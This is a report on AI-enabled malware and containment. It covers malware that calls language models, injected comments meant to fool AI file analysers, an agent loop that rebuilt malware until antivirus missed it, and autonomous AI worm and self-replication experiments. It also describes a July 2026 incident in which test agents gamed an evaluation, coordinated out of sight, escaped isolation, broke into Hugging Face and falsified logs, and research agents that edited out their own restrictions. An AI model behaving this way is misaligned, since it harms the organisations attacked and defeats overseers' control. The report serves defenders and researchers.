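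Cancelling a key disrupts PROMPTSTEAL more, because it cannot collect anything without commands from the model. Google thinks PROMPTSTEAL's keys were probably stolen, in which case their rightful owners could also cancel them. CLOSEDQUORUM is harder to stop this way because, TechSpot reports, it can continue when one of its services is unavailable. Suppose it could run on any one of its four models, and each provider independently had an 80% chance of cancelling its key within a day. The chance that all four would do so, stopping the malware, is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

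Some malware uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so it doesn't need its own API key. QUIETVAULT, which Google has observed in real operations, steals passwords and similar secrets from software developers and uses the victim's AI tools to search for more. These requests may look to the AI provider like the customer's own.

An attacker can also run an open-weight model instead of relying on a provider. If the model is on the attacker's server, the malware must contact that server, and defenders can block its address once they know it. If the model is on the victim's machine, its large file is hard to hide. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 750 megabytes. Hortea and colleagues found that a model with that many parameters often failed to write working programs. Malware could instead use a larger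 model that the victim already had.

### Text written to mislead AI analysers

Security companies now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware contains text meant to influence the result. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the script as a harmless prime number generator, though none of its code generates prime numbers.

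The comment has no effect when the script runs. It can work only if a model analysing the file treats the comment as an instruction from the analyst. Talos tested several techniques of this kind, and the best of them changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Ordinary signatures and behaviour monitors do not interpret the comment, so it cannot mislead them.

Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect the text because it has to be readable to have any effect. This is clearly true of text they have seen before. Over 15 months, Talos found the FRUITSHELL comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors, so one signature for the comment would have detected them all. Attackers could easily reword the comment to evade a fixed signature. A classifier could still look for any passage addressed to an AI analyser, since few ordinary programs contain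 one, although a security researcher's test files might. Fetterman mainly recommends building analysis systems that treat text from a sample as evidence, never as an instruction.

### How much of this malware reaches victims

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Unit 42, 2026) suggests that malware using language models was rare in real attacks at first. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from its customers' computers. Only 12 samples, or 3%, appeared in those records, and all 12 had triggered alerts. Most of the others were demonstrations, test files or conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached.

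Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 samples as consulting a language model during an attack, so they provide little evidence about malware that does. Seven were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was written with help from a language model. Its developers compiled all seven within six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI-assisted work. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations.

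Unit 42's method is also a poor way to count malware that changes, because it relied on a collection of 405 file hashes. If the hourly variant of PROMPTFLUX had worked on 100 machines for a day, it would have produced 2,400 different files, and a search for the hash of one captured copy would probably have found none of them. The customer records also end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, so they cannot support a conclusion about 2026.

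Fetterman reached a similar view of the early period by a different method. About a year after LAMEHUG appeared, he could find only nine or so named families of malware that used AI, some of them research prototypes. CAIRN has since found about 20 more samples, according to TechSpot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a follow-up from February, reports that attackers increasingly used AI in late 2025, mainly to speed up target research, deception and malware development. This work happens on the attacker's side, so searching captured files for prompts and keys would miss it.

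### GTG-20006 and the rebuild loop

The strongest case of AI helping malware escape detection comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its Claude models. It describes an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operation focused on government, military and diplomatic targets in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and on drone makers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the operation hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count of more than 20 includes targets in the planning and reconnaissance stages, so it may have broken into fewer.

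The attackers had their own set of tools, including two families of malware for Windows and a program that stole passwords from browsers. They used AI agents to maintain these tools in a rebuild loop:

1. Agents monitored whether known security products detected any of the malware.
2. When a product did, agents altered the malware and rebuilt it.
3. They repeated this until the products no longer detected it.
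4. The new version went to disposable servers, from which victims' machines downloaded it.

People chose the targets and occasionally revised the agents' written procedures. Anthropic says the agents carried out the alterations autonomously.

The mutation engine stayed on the attackers' side, as in the Storm Worm's server-side repacking. Anthropic's account gives no sign that the malware itself called a model, so a search for prompts or keys on victims' machines would probably have found nothing. GTG-20006's agents responded to detections and could change whatever part of the program had caused them, whereas Storm's server kept repacking the same program whether or not anyone had detected the last file.

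The attackers still depended on Anthropic's service for their agents, so Anthropic could discover and disrupt the operation, which no antivirus company could have done from the malware alone. But Anthropic can act only against attackers who use its models, and they can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model themselves.

Anthropic's report omits the number of rebuilds, the time each one took, the names of the products the malware evaded, and how often the altered malware still worked. Anthropic mentions that in July Microsoft had described how the operation reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. That supports part of the account, but the only evidence for the rebuild loop comes from Anthropic.

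### A race between signature and rebuild

A simple calculation shows why the time a rebuild takes matters. Suppose that each new version goes undetected for d hours, until a signature for it reaches the victims' machines. The attackers then need r hours to produce a version that the signature does not match. The cycle lasts d + r hours, and the signature works for r of them. The share of time during which the malware is detectable is therefore

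r / (d + r).

If a signature takes 24 hours and a rebuild takes 72, the share is 72/96, or 75%. If agents reduce the rebuild to one hour, the share falls to 1/25, or 4%. The table adds a column for a defence that reacts in 15 minutes, about the time Microsoft took to send out new protections after identifying the Dofoil outbreak. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of GTG-20006.

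| Time to rebuild | Detectable if a signature takes 24 hours | Detectable if a signature takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 75% | 99.7% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 0.3% | 25% |

How much of the time the malware is detectable depends only on the ratio of the attackers' rebuild time to the defenders' response time. To keep it detectable 75% of the time, defenders must respond three times as fast as attackers rebuild. If a rebuild took one hour, defenders would have 20 minutes to obtain a sample, write a signature, test it for false positives and deliver it.

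The calculation assumes that attackers wait for a detection before rebuilding. If they keep a finished spare ready, r is close to zero and signatures hardly help. The calculation may also underestimate d. Storm's emails reached so many people that security companies quickly had samples. An espionage group sends its malware to a few chosen targets, so a copy may take weeks to reach an analyst. Anthropic also reports that some of GTG-20006's malware was designed to freeze security updates on the victim's machine, which would stop new signatures from reaching it.

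Other considerations favour defenders. The time r covers every attempt until one passes, and more attempts fail when a signature matches something hard to change. If each attempt takes an hour and one in four succeeds, r averages four hours, and the share of time the malware is detectable rises from 4% to 4/28, or 14%. Defenders can increase r further by using signatures for several different parts of the malware, so that the agents have to change all of those parts.

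Agents can also only check their work against defences whose verdicts they can see, such as a popular antivirus product. An organisation's own monitoring rules and file reputation systems are much harder to test against. Behavioural detection avoids the delay when it recognises a new version the first time that version runs. Anthropic does not say how the rebuilt malware fared against any of these defences.

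### Who bears the cost

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new signature used to force attackers to spend time and money changing their tools. With a rebuild loop, attackers can change them with little extra time or money, while defenders must do another round of analysis. Anthropic is more cautious about speed, saying that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

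The argument about cost is convincing for signatures that match one version of one program, but much weaker for defences that do not depend on the malware's code. GTG-20006 mainly got into organisations through phishing that abused the genuine sign-in process for cloud email. Rebuilding malware does not help an attacker once an organisation has blocked that route, for example by disabling that type of sign-in where nobody needs it.

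Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) placed more emphasis on such defences in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its judgement that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The attackers were using frameworks in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, but none of those weaknesses was new. The frameworks worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect.

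The two assessments are compatible because they concern different attacks. The NCSC described many incidents in which agents broke in through familiar weaknesses. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and GTG-20006 worked hard to avoid notice. An agency's summary of what it has seen is also likely to underrepresent operations that stay hidden. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

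Organisations also do not always prevent the attacks they could. Code-Red spread through machines whose administrators had not installed an available patch. Agents that search exhaustively give organisations less time to fix such weaknesses. In the NCSC's example, an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. In December the NCSC warned more sharply, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

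## The adaptive AI worm experiment of 2026

People chose the targets for the malware that GTG-20006's agents rebuilt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes an experimental worm that found its own targets and worked out how to break into each one. An agent, which is an AI model that can use tools to carry out a series of actions, directed each copy. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm only on an isolated network and withheld details that would help someone rebuild it.

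### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

The network consisted of 33 virtual machines. Most imitated Linux and Windows servers and workstations, and a few imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted weaknesses on all of them. Some were documented software flaws, and others were setup mistakes, such as a default password. Each run began with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

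To spread to a machine, the worm had to identify a weakness, gain an administrator's access and start a new copy there. The table gives the averages over 15 runs:

| Stage | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Gained administrator's access | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a new copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm exploited 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues put this share at 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure, but 73.8% is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm went on to exploit (23.1 divided by 31.3).

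New copies went on to make copies of their own, for as many as seven generations and 5.1 on average.

Single attempts to gain access often failed. Guan and colleagues report that 44% succeeded, but their counts for the individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The higher figure probably leaves out attempts in which the worm never identified the weakness. In about two thirds of the failures to exploit a known weakness, the model had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code.

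The worm made up for this by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 34% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 71% after three attempts and 92% after six. The actual success rate varied between machines. On one, the first attempt succeeded in every run, while on another, only one of 54 attempts succeeded.

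### The same code, a different attack

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out polymorphic code and other features that would have made the worm harder to detect. Each copy carried much the same program, including ready-made tools for routine jobs such as installing the worm. The attacks varied because the model examined each machine, identified a possible weakness, tried an approach and revised it if it failed.

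Compare two harmless programs that deliver the text HELLO to every machine in an office. One is metamorphic and the other adaptive:

| Program | Its code on two machines | How it delivers the text |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic | Different | By email both times |
| Adaptive | The same | By email to one machine, through a shared folder to the other |

A signature for the code would catch every copy of the adaptive program, but blocking email would not stop it. Blocking email would stop the metamorphic program, though each copy would need its own signature.

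A signature taken from one copy of the Toronto worm might therefore have matched most of the others, but the experiment did not test this because no antivirus program ran on the network. The code did sometimes change. On several occasions an agent edited its own program, without being instructed to, to remove a restriction that the researchers had built in, such as a list of machines it must not attack. The barriers that isolated the network ran outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not change them, and the worm did not escape.

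Small edits like these would evade detection by a hash of the edited file but leave many byte strings intact. An attacker could also combine the two kinds of variation by adding a mutation engine to the worm or rebuilding it whenever a security product detected it.

### Why one patch does not stop it

The WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 machines in 2017 through a single Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. Only one of the 33 machines on the test network had that flaw. A worm that depended on it could have taken over only that machine, and the patch would have stopped it, whereas the same patch would have protected just one of the 33 machines from the adaptive worm.

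Patching everything would have helped more, but not enough, because the network's inventory lists a documented software flaw in the planned route into only 15 of the 33 machines. The routes into the other 18 relied entirely on weak or reused passwords, bad settings and errors in custom-written software. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* makes the same point about weak passwords and careless set-ups, which no software update can correct. A filter like Shield's has the same limit as a patch because each covers a single flaw.

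Individual repairs still matter. Real organisations run the same software on many machines, so one patch would usually protect more than one machine. Repairing a machine can also protect others indirectly. The planned route into five of the test machines began with a password stored elsewhere on the network, so securing the machines that held those passwords could have kept the worm out of these five.

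Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained administrator access to them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It did not need to discover the flaws itself, because the researchers' system supplied public information about them while it ran, including instructions for exploiting two of the three. The result shows that a model can use information published after its training ended, so an organisation cannot assume that a worm knows only the flaws that were public when it was built. Human attackers already act quickly on new information, and they exploited one of the three flaws within 10 hours of its publication.

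### Conditions that favoured the worm

Every machine was meant to be vulnerable, although a set-up error left one impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs. Every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus program or active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested the worm's reasoning about individual weaknesses but did not test whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or survive active defenders.

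The first of these conditions greatly affects how many attempts the worm needs. At a success rate of 34%, it needed about three attempts for each machine it took over. If only one machine in ten had a weakness it could exploit, and the worm could not identify those machines in advance, it would need about 29 attempts per machine.

Even under these conditions the worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to make such worms spread faster.

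In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, they had accidentally packaged a file of administrators' passwords with the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly, because with valid passwords they no longer had to spend days working out how to break in. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one that they overlooked, which set off a second wave of infections.

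The worm's use of stolen computing power is less well tested than its spread. By design, a copy on a machine with a GPU runs its own model, and copies on smaller devices send their requests to it. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm therefore has no single point of failure and costs the attacker nothing per new infection. In the main runs, however, a pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network served all 15 experiments. Every request travelled back through the chain of infected machines to the starting machine, which passed it to the pool, so those runs could not show whether the worm would survive the loss of its first machine.

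The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines where they had already given the worm administrator access. The worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When it did not have to install a model, it succeeded in 94% of attempts. The parts of a self-sustaining worm therefore work, but the main runs did not combine them.

### Copying the whole model to each target

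A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested a more demanding form of replication, in which every new copy had its own model (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They told an agent to break into a named server through a vulnerable web application, then copy the model's parameters, the software around it and its instructions to that server. A run counted as a success if the model on the new machine answered requests.

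| Model | What it copied | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
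| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |

These counts leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19% to 7% and that of GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%. The commercial models had no access to their own parameters, so only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The three Claude models came out within nine months of one another, and their rise from 6% to 81% is the strongest evidence in the study that the task is quickly becoming easier.

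Air and colleagues also set up a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B moved through three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time, before the researchers stopped it. If its 33% success rate applied at every step, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The chain shows that such spread is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

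For the number of copies to grow, each copy must produce more than one other on average. At a 33% success rate, each would have to attack more than three suitable targets before someone shut it down. In the later steps of a similar test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9% and then 6% of the time. At 6%, each copy would need about 17 targets.

Suitable targets are scarce because they need GPUs with enough memory and, for the largest Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of parameters. Simile's first generation was about 32 kilobytes. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that a worm could both reach and break into. Their agents did not have to search because the instructions named the target. Each target also had a single, easy weakness and no defences, and stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

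The Toronto worm avoids part of this problem because it can infect devices that cannot run a model, such as printers and cameras. But a copy on one of these devices can do nothing new unless it can reach a machine that runs a model.

### Traces the worms left

Guan and colleagues observed three consistent patterns in the worm's behaviour:

- Infected machines made regular connections on unusual network ports.
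- The worm automatically added its own access keys to machines.
- It tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another.

None of these depends on which weakness the worm exploited, so a monitor could look for them without knowing how it got in. In two runs, an agent also arranged, without instruction, for its copy to restart automatically, much as Dofoil did before Windows Defender detected it. Failed attempts are another possible clue. An average run had about 44 of them on a network of 33 machines, according to the counts for individual machines.

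Guan and colleagues warn that defenders should not expect these traces to last. They had not tried to hide the worm, and a future attacker could have the model imitate normal traffic or remove evidence. The warning is reasonable, although nobody tested how well a small model would do this, and the one in the experiment often failed at simpler tasks. Hiding would also require more requests to the model, which would slow the worm further.

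Copying a whole model leaves larger traces, including the file transfer, heavy GPU use and a new program serving the model. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour requires a steady 264 megabits per second. Air and colleagues point out that the agents varied how they transferred and set up the model, and that companies working with AI routinely move large models. The parameters can stay the same from copy to copy, so a hash could identify them. But a public model's hash also matches every legitimate download, so a match is evidence of an attack only on a machine that has no reason to hold the model.

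Each replication in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes, while the researchers cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. The Toronto worm took five days to reach half its network, which is also less than that median.

### How urgent the threat is

Two outside experts doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly expected a far less alarming outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Dan Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, said of the Toronto worm that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off defences (The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*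 (2026)). The lack of defences in both experiments supports these objections, but the experts had no test results from a defended network.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins raised a different objection, that self-replication is probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary attacks on software flaws. In Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, called the worm a "wake-up call" but added that the same technology can help defenders find and repair weaknesses. These views are compatible because fixing known flaws and weak passwords protects against both ordinary criminals and a worm of this kind.

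Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, give a more specific reason to doubt that the Toronto worm could cause damage on WannaCry's scale. They argue that the main obstacle to such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that needs no user action and gives extensive control. The Toronto worm found no new flaws, so it did not overcome this obstacle. It relied on finding an ordinary weakness on each machine, which is slower but does not require an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti surveyed only about 20 people at a time. The median expert expected AI to make elite exploits widely available in 2031, but Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative because models improved so much in 2026.

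In October, Anthropic warned that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of the year. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the tests behind the warning. In a simulation, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in four of five trials. The researchers also linked 15 cheap television boxes to run a model with about 26 billion parameters, too large for any one of them. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that speed, an attack requiring 300 replies of 200 tokens each would take almost two days. Anthropic acknowledged that no complete malicious program of this kind had yet appeared. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi'anxin, took the long-term danger seriously but thought such worms could currently spread only to a very limited extent.

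## Containing AI agents that change themselves

An AI agent combines a model with ordinary software, and either can change without the other. Copies of the Toronto worm carried much the same program but attacked each machine differently. Other agents revise their instructions or rewrite their own code as they work. A signature can match only something stored in a file or sent over a network, so how well it works depends on which part of the agent changes.

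### The parts that can change

A harmless agent that greets visitors to an office could change in any of these ways:

| Part | Example of a change | What a signature could match |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | It greets one visitor aloud and emails the next | The text of a command, if the agent repeats it exactly |
| Prompt and memory | It notes that Ada prefers French | A distinctive sentence, until the agent rewords it |
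| Tools and program code | It writes a new program to print name badges | Byte strings or a file hash, as with any program |
| Model weights (its parameters) | Further training makes it more talkative | A hash of the file that holds the weights |

Changing one part of an agent can alter how the whole agent behaves. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into systems it was supposed to leave alone. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The weights were the same in both cases, so a hash of them could not distinguish the dangerous agent from the safer one.

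A hash can also fail to identify a model whose behaviour has barely changed. Compressing the weights to save memory alters almost every byte of the file, yet the compressed model usually gives similar answers. Some training methods leave the original file untouched, so its hash still matches, and store the changes in a small extra file that can alter the model's behaviour considerably.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

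The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one agent that writes software and builds up an archive of its descendants:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
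2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The system favours parents that score well but have few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.3. The system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, so the search does not depend on a single line of descent.

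Over 80 rounds, the system increased the share of tasks it solved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when only the latest agent was kept. Zhang and colleagues ran all the experiments in isolation under human oversight.

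For containment, the agent's gain in ability matters more than its new code. Eighty rounds produce at most 80 new programs, as many as the Storm Worm's server made in 80 minutes. But the last agent solved more than twice as many tasks as the first, so an organisation that had tested its barriers only against the first would know little about how they would hold against the last.

Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents ran on existing models whose weights never changed, and they could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Each agent also had to remain able to edit code, including its own. This requirement should keep its code readable to a defender who uses the same model, by the argument Lakhotia and colleagues made about metamorphic viruses.

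These limits are design choices. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, which leaves no pause for anyone to inspect the new version. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the weights for future work because it takes a great deal of computing power.

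### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can also become dangerous without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and found it even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some cases, the model's safety training became less effective as the agent accumulated memories. In others, the agent introduced security flaws through tools it had created and reused.

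Suppose the greeting agent records in its memory which conversations earn high ratings, and visitors who ask for the door code rate it highly when it tells them. After enough such entries, it might offer the code to everyone. Each entry accurately records a rating, and neither the program nor the weights have changed, so a scanner would find nothing malicious to match.

An operator could test the agent regularly and restore an earlier copy of its memory if its safety declined. The agent would lose anything useful it had learned since that copy was made. A flawed tool is easier to find than a flawed memory because it is ordinary code, but the agent may already have used it in many places.

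### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat.

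METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a shared service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

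OpenAI was evaluating these models, not training them, so their weights stayed fixed during the attack. The agents changed through what they read. They used the message board as a shared memory, where they found instructions based on other agents' discoveries, and to exchange tools. Of 533 agents on the board before the attack, over 90% soon took part.

The timeline below combines METR's findings with accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Times are in UTC.

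| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network. On-call staff trace this to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service. It rebuilds the service and closes the routes they used |
| 8 July | A day after testing resumes, agents reach the internet by a different route and start a new message board |
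| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's systems, then run commands on them |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reveals agents inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
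| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models that drove the attack |

### What revealed the agents and what stopped them

Behaviour triggered every alert in this timeline. OpenAI noticed network probing, an outage and unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used a language model to sort through its security data, and that correlating several anomalies exposed the intrusion.

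noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but that nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for the training organisation SANS that the individual probes fell below the threshold for an alert. Weak signs are much stronger evidence when combined, as with the features in a learned classifier, so a system that judges each event separately can miss an attack.

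The agents' failures made them harder to follow. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

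Two separate events ended the attack. METR could not determine why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by then. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off network access and revoked the stolen credentials. METR found agents that noticed the change and did not get around it. One told the others that its credential no longer worked, and another assumed the error came from an overloaded server and decided to wait.

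The last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took much longer, continuing its tests for 22 days after the first alert. On 19 July, its staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping them. This account of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself, because its agreement with METR excluded the subject.

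OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, but METR's findings give it some support. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions, mostly as small experiments. They showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, in which they often stated that they meant to cheat.

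### Where recognising code helped

None of the accounts credits a malware signature with discovering or stopping the attack. Exact matching was useful afterwards, mostly on things other than code:

- OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were investigating the same incident when they compared stolen credentials, the name of a server and an account on an outside service.
- OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the name of the area that held the message board, followed by "zz". Agents had adopted these two letters as the start of every message.
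- Hugging Face compared its published software with known good hashes and confirmed that the agents had not altered it.

The "zz" search worked because the agents had to recognise one another's messages. They could have agreed on a different marker, but if every agent could find it, so could an investigator who had read a few transcripts.

Encryption limited such searches. According to noze, a plain search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after applying the agents' encryption key. Scanners in the 1990s dealt with encrypted viruses in much the same way.

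Recognising malicious code proved much harder than confirming that good code was intact. The agents had left test software around Hugging Face's systems, and Lee reports that staff could not distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to identify the dangerous files.

### What each containment measure depends on

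| Measure | What it assumes stays fixed | What defeats it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File signatures | Bytes in the agent's program, tools or weights | Changed code or weights | Little to run, but analysts need a sample first |
| Behaviour monitoring | Something the agent has to do | Changed actions that look normal | False alarms, and staff to act on real ones |
| Patching | The flaw the agent uses | A switch to another flaw, a password or a bad setting | Testing, restarts and a separate patch for each flaw |
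| Rate limits | A need to contact many new machines quickly | Slower actions, or a list of targets | Delays for some legitimate programs |
| Network segmentation | The routes between parts of a network | Control of a service that connects the parts | Less sharing, and upkeep of every exception |
| Allowing only approved programs | The list of programs that may run | Use of an approved program for the agent's own ends | Useful new software has to wait for approval |
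| Revoking credentials | The set of credentials the agent can use | New credentials, stolen or forged | Interruption for legitimate users |
| Revoking model access | Dependence on one provider | A switch to another provider or an open-weight model | Legitimate customers cut off by mistake |
| Cutting off computing power | The machines that run the model | Copies on other machines | Loss of all other work on those machines |

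An agent that only rewrites its code evades file signatures but few other defenses. Where only approved programs may run, rewriting can even get the agent blocked, because each new version is missing from the approved list. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are written in Python, and Python code runs inside another program called an interpreter. If the interpreter is on the list and individual scripts are not checked, every version of the agent can run.

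The other measures fail when an agent changes what it does or gains new resources. OpenAI's repairs in early July show how quickly a patch can lose its value. Agents tried and failed three times to reach the internet through the rebuilt service on 6 July. They succeeded less than two days after the rebuild, through a previously unknown flaw, which nobody could have patched. A SANS panel nevertheless concluded that nothing in the attack was new. This is compatible with the flaw being unknown, since intruders have always looked for unknown flaws and used stolen passwords.

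OpenAI's network segmentation failed because it allowed an exception. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they got software packages from a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI initially responded by blocking all outbound traffic from its research machines. Cohen had predicted in the 1980s that cautious limits on sharing would lead gradually to isolation. OpenAI has since adopted less restrictive measures, removing the package service from the test environment and putting two independent network barriers around high-risk work.

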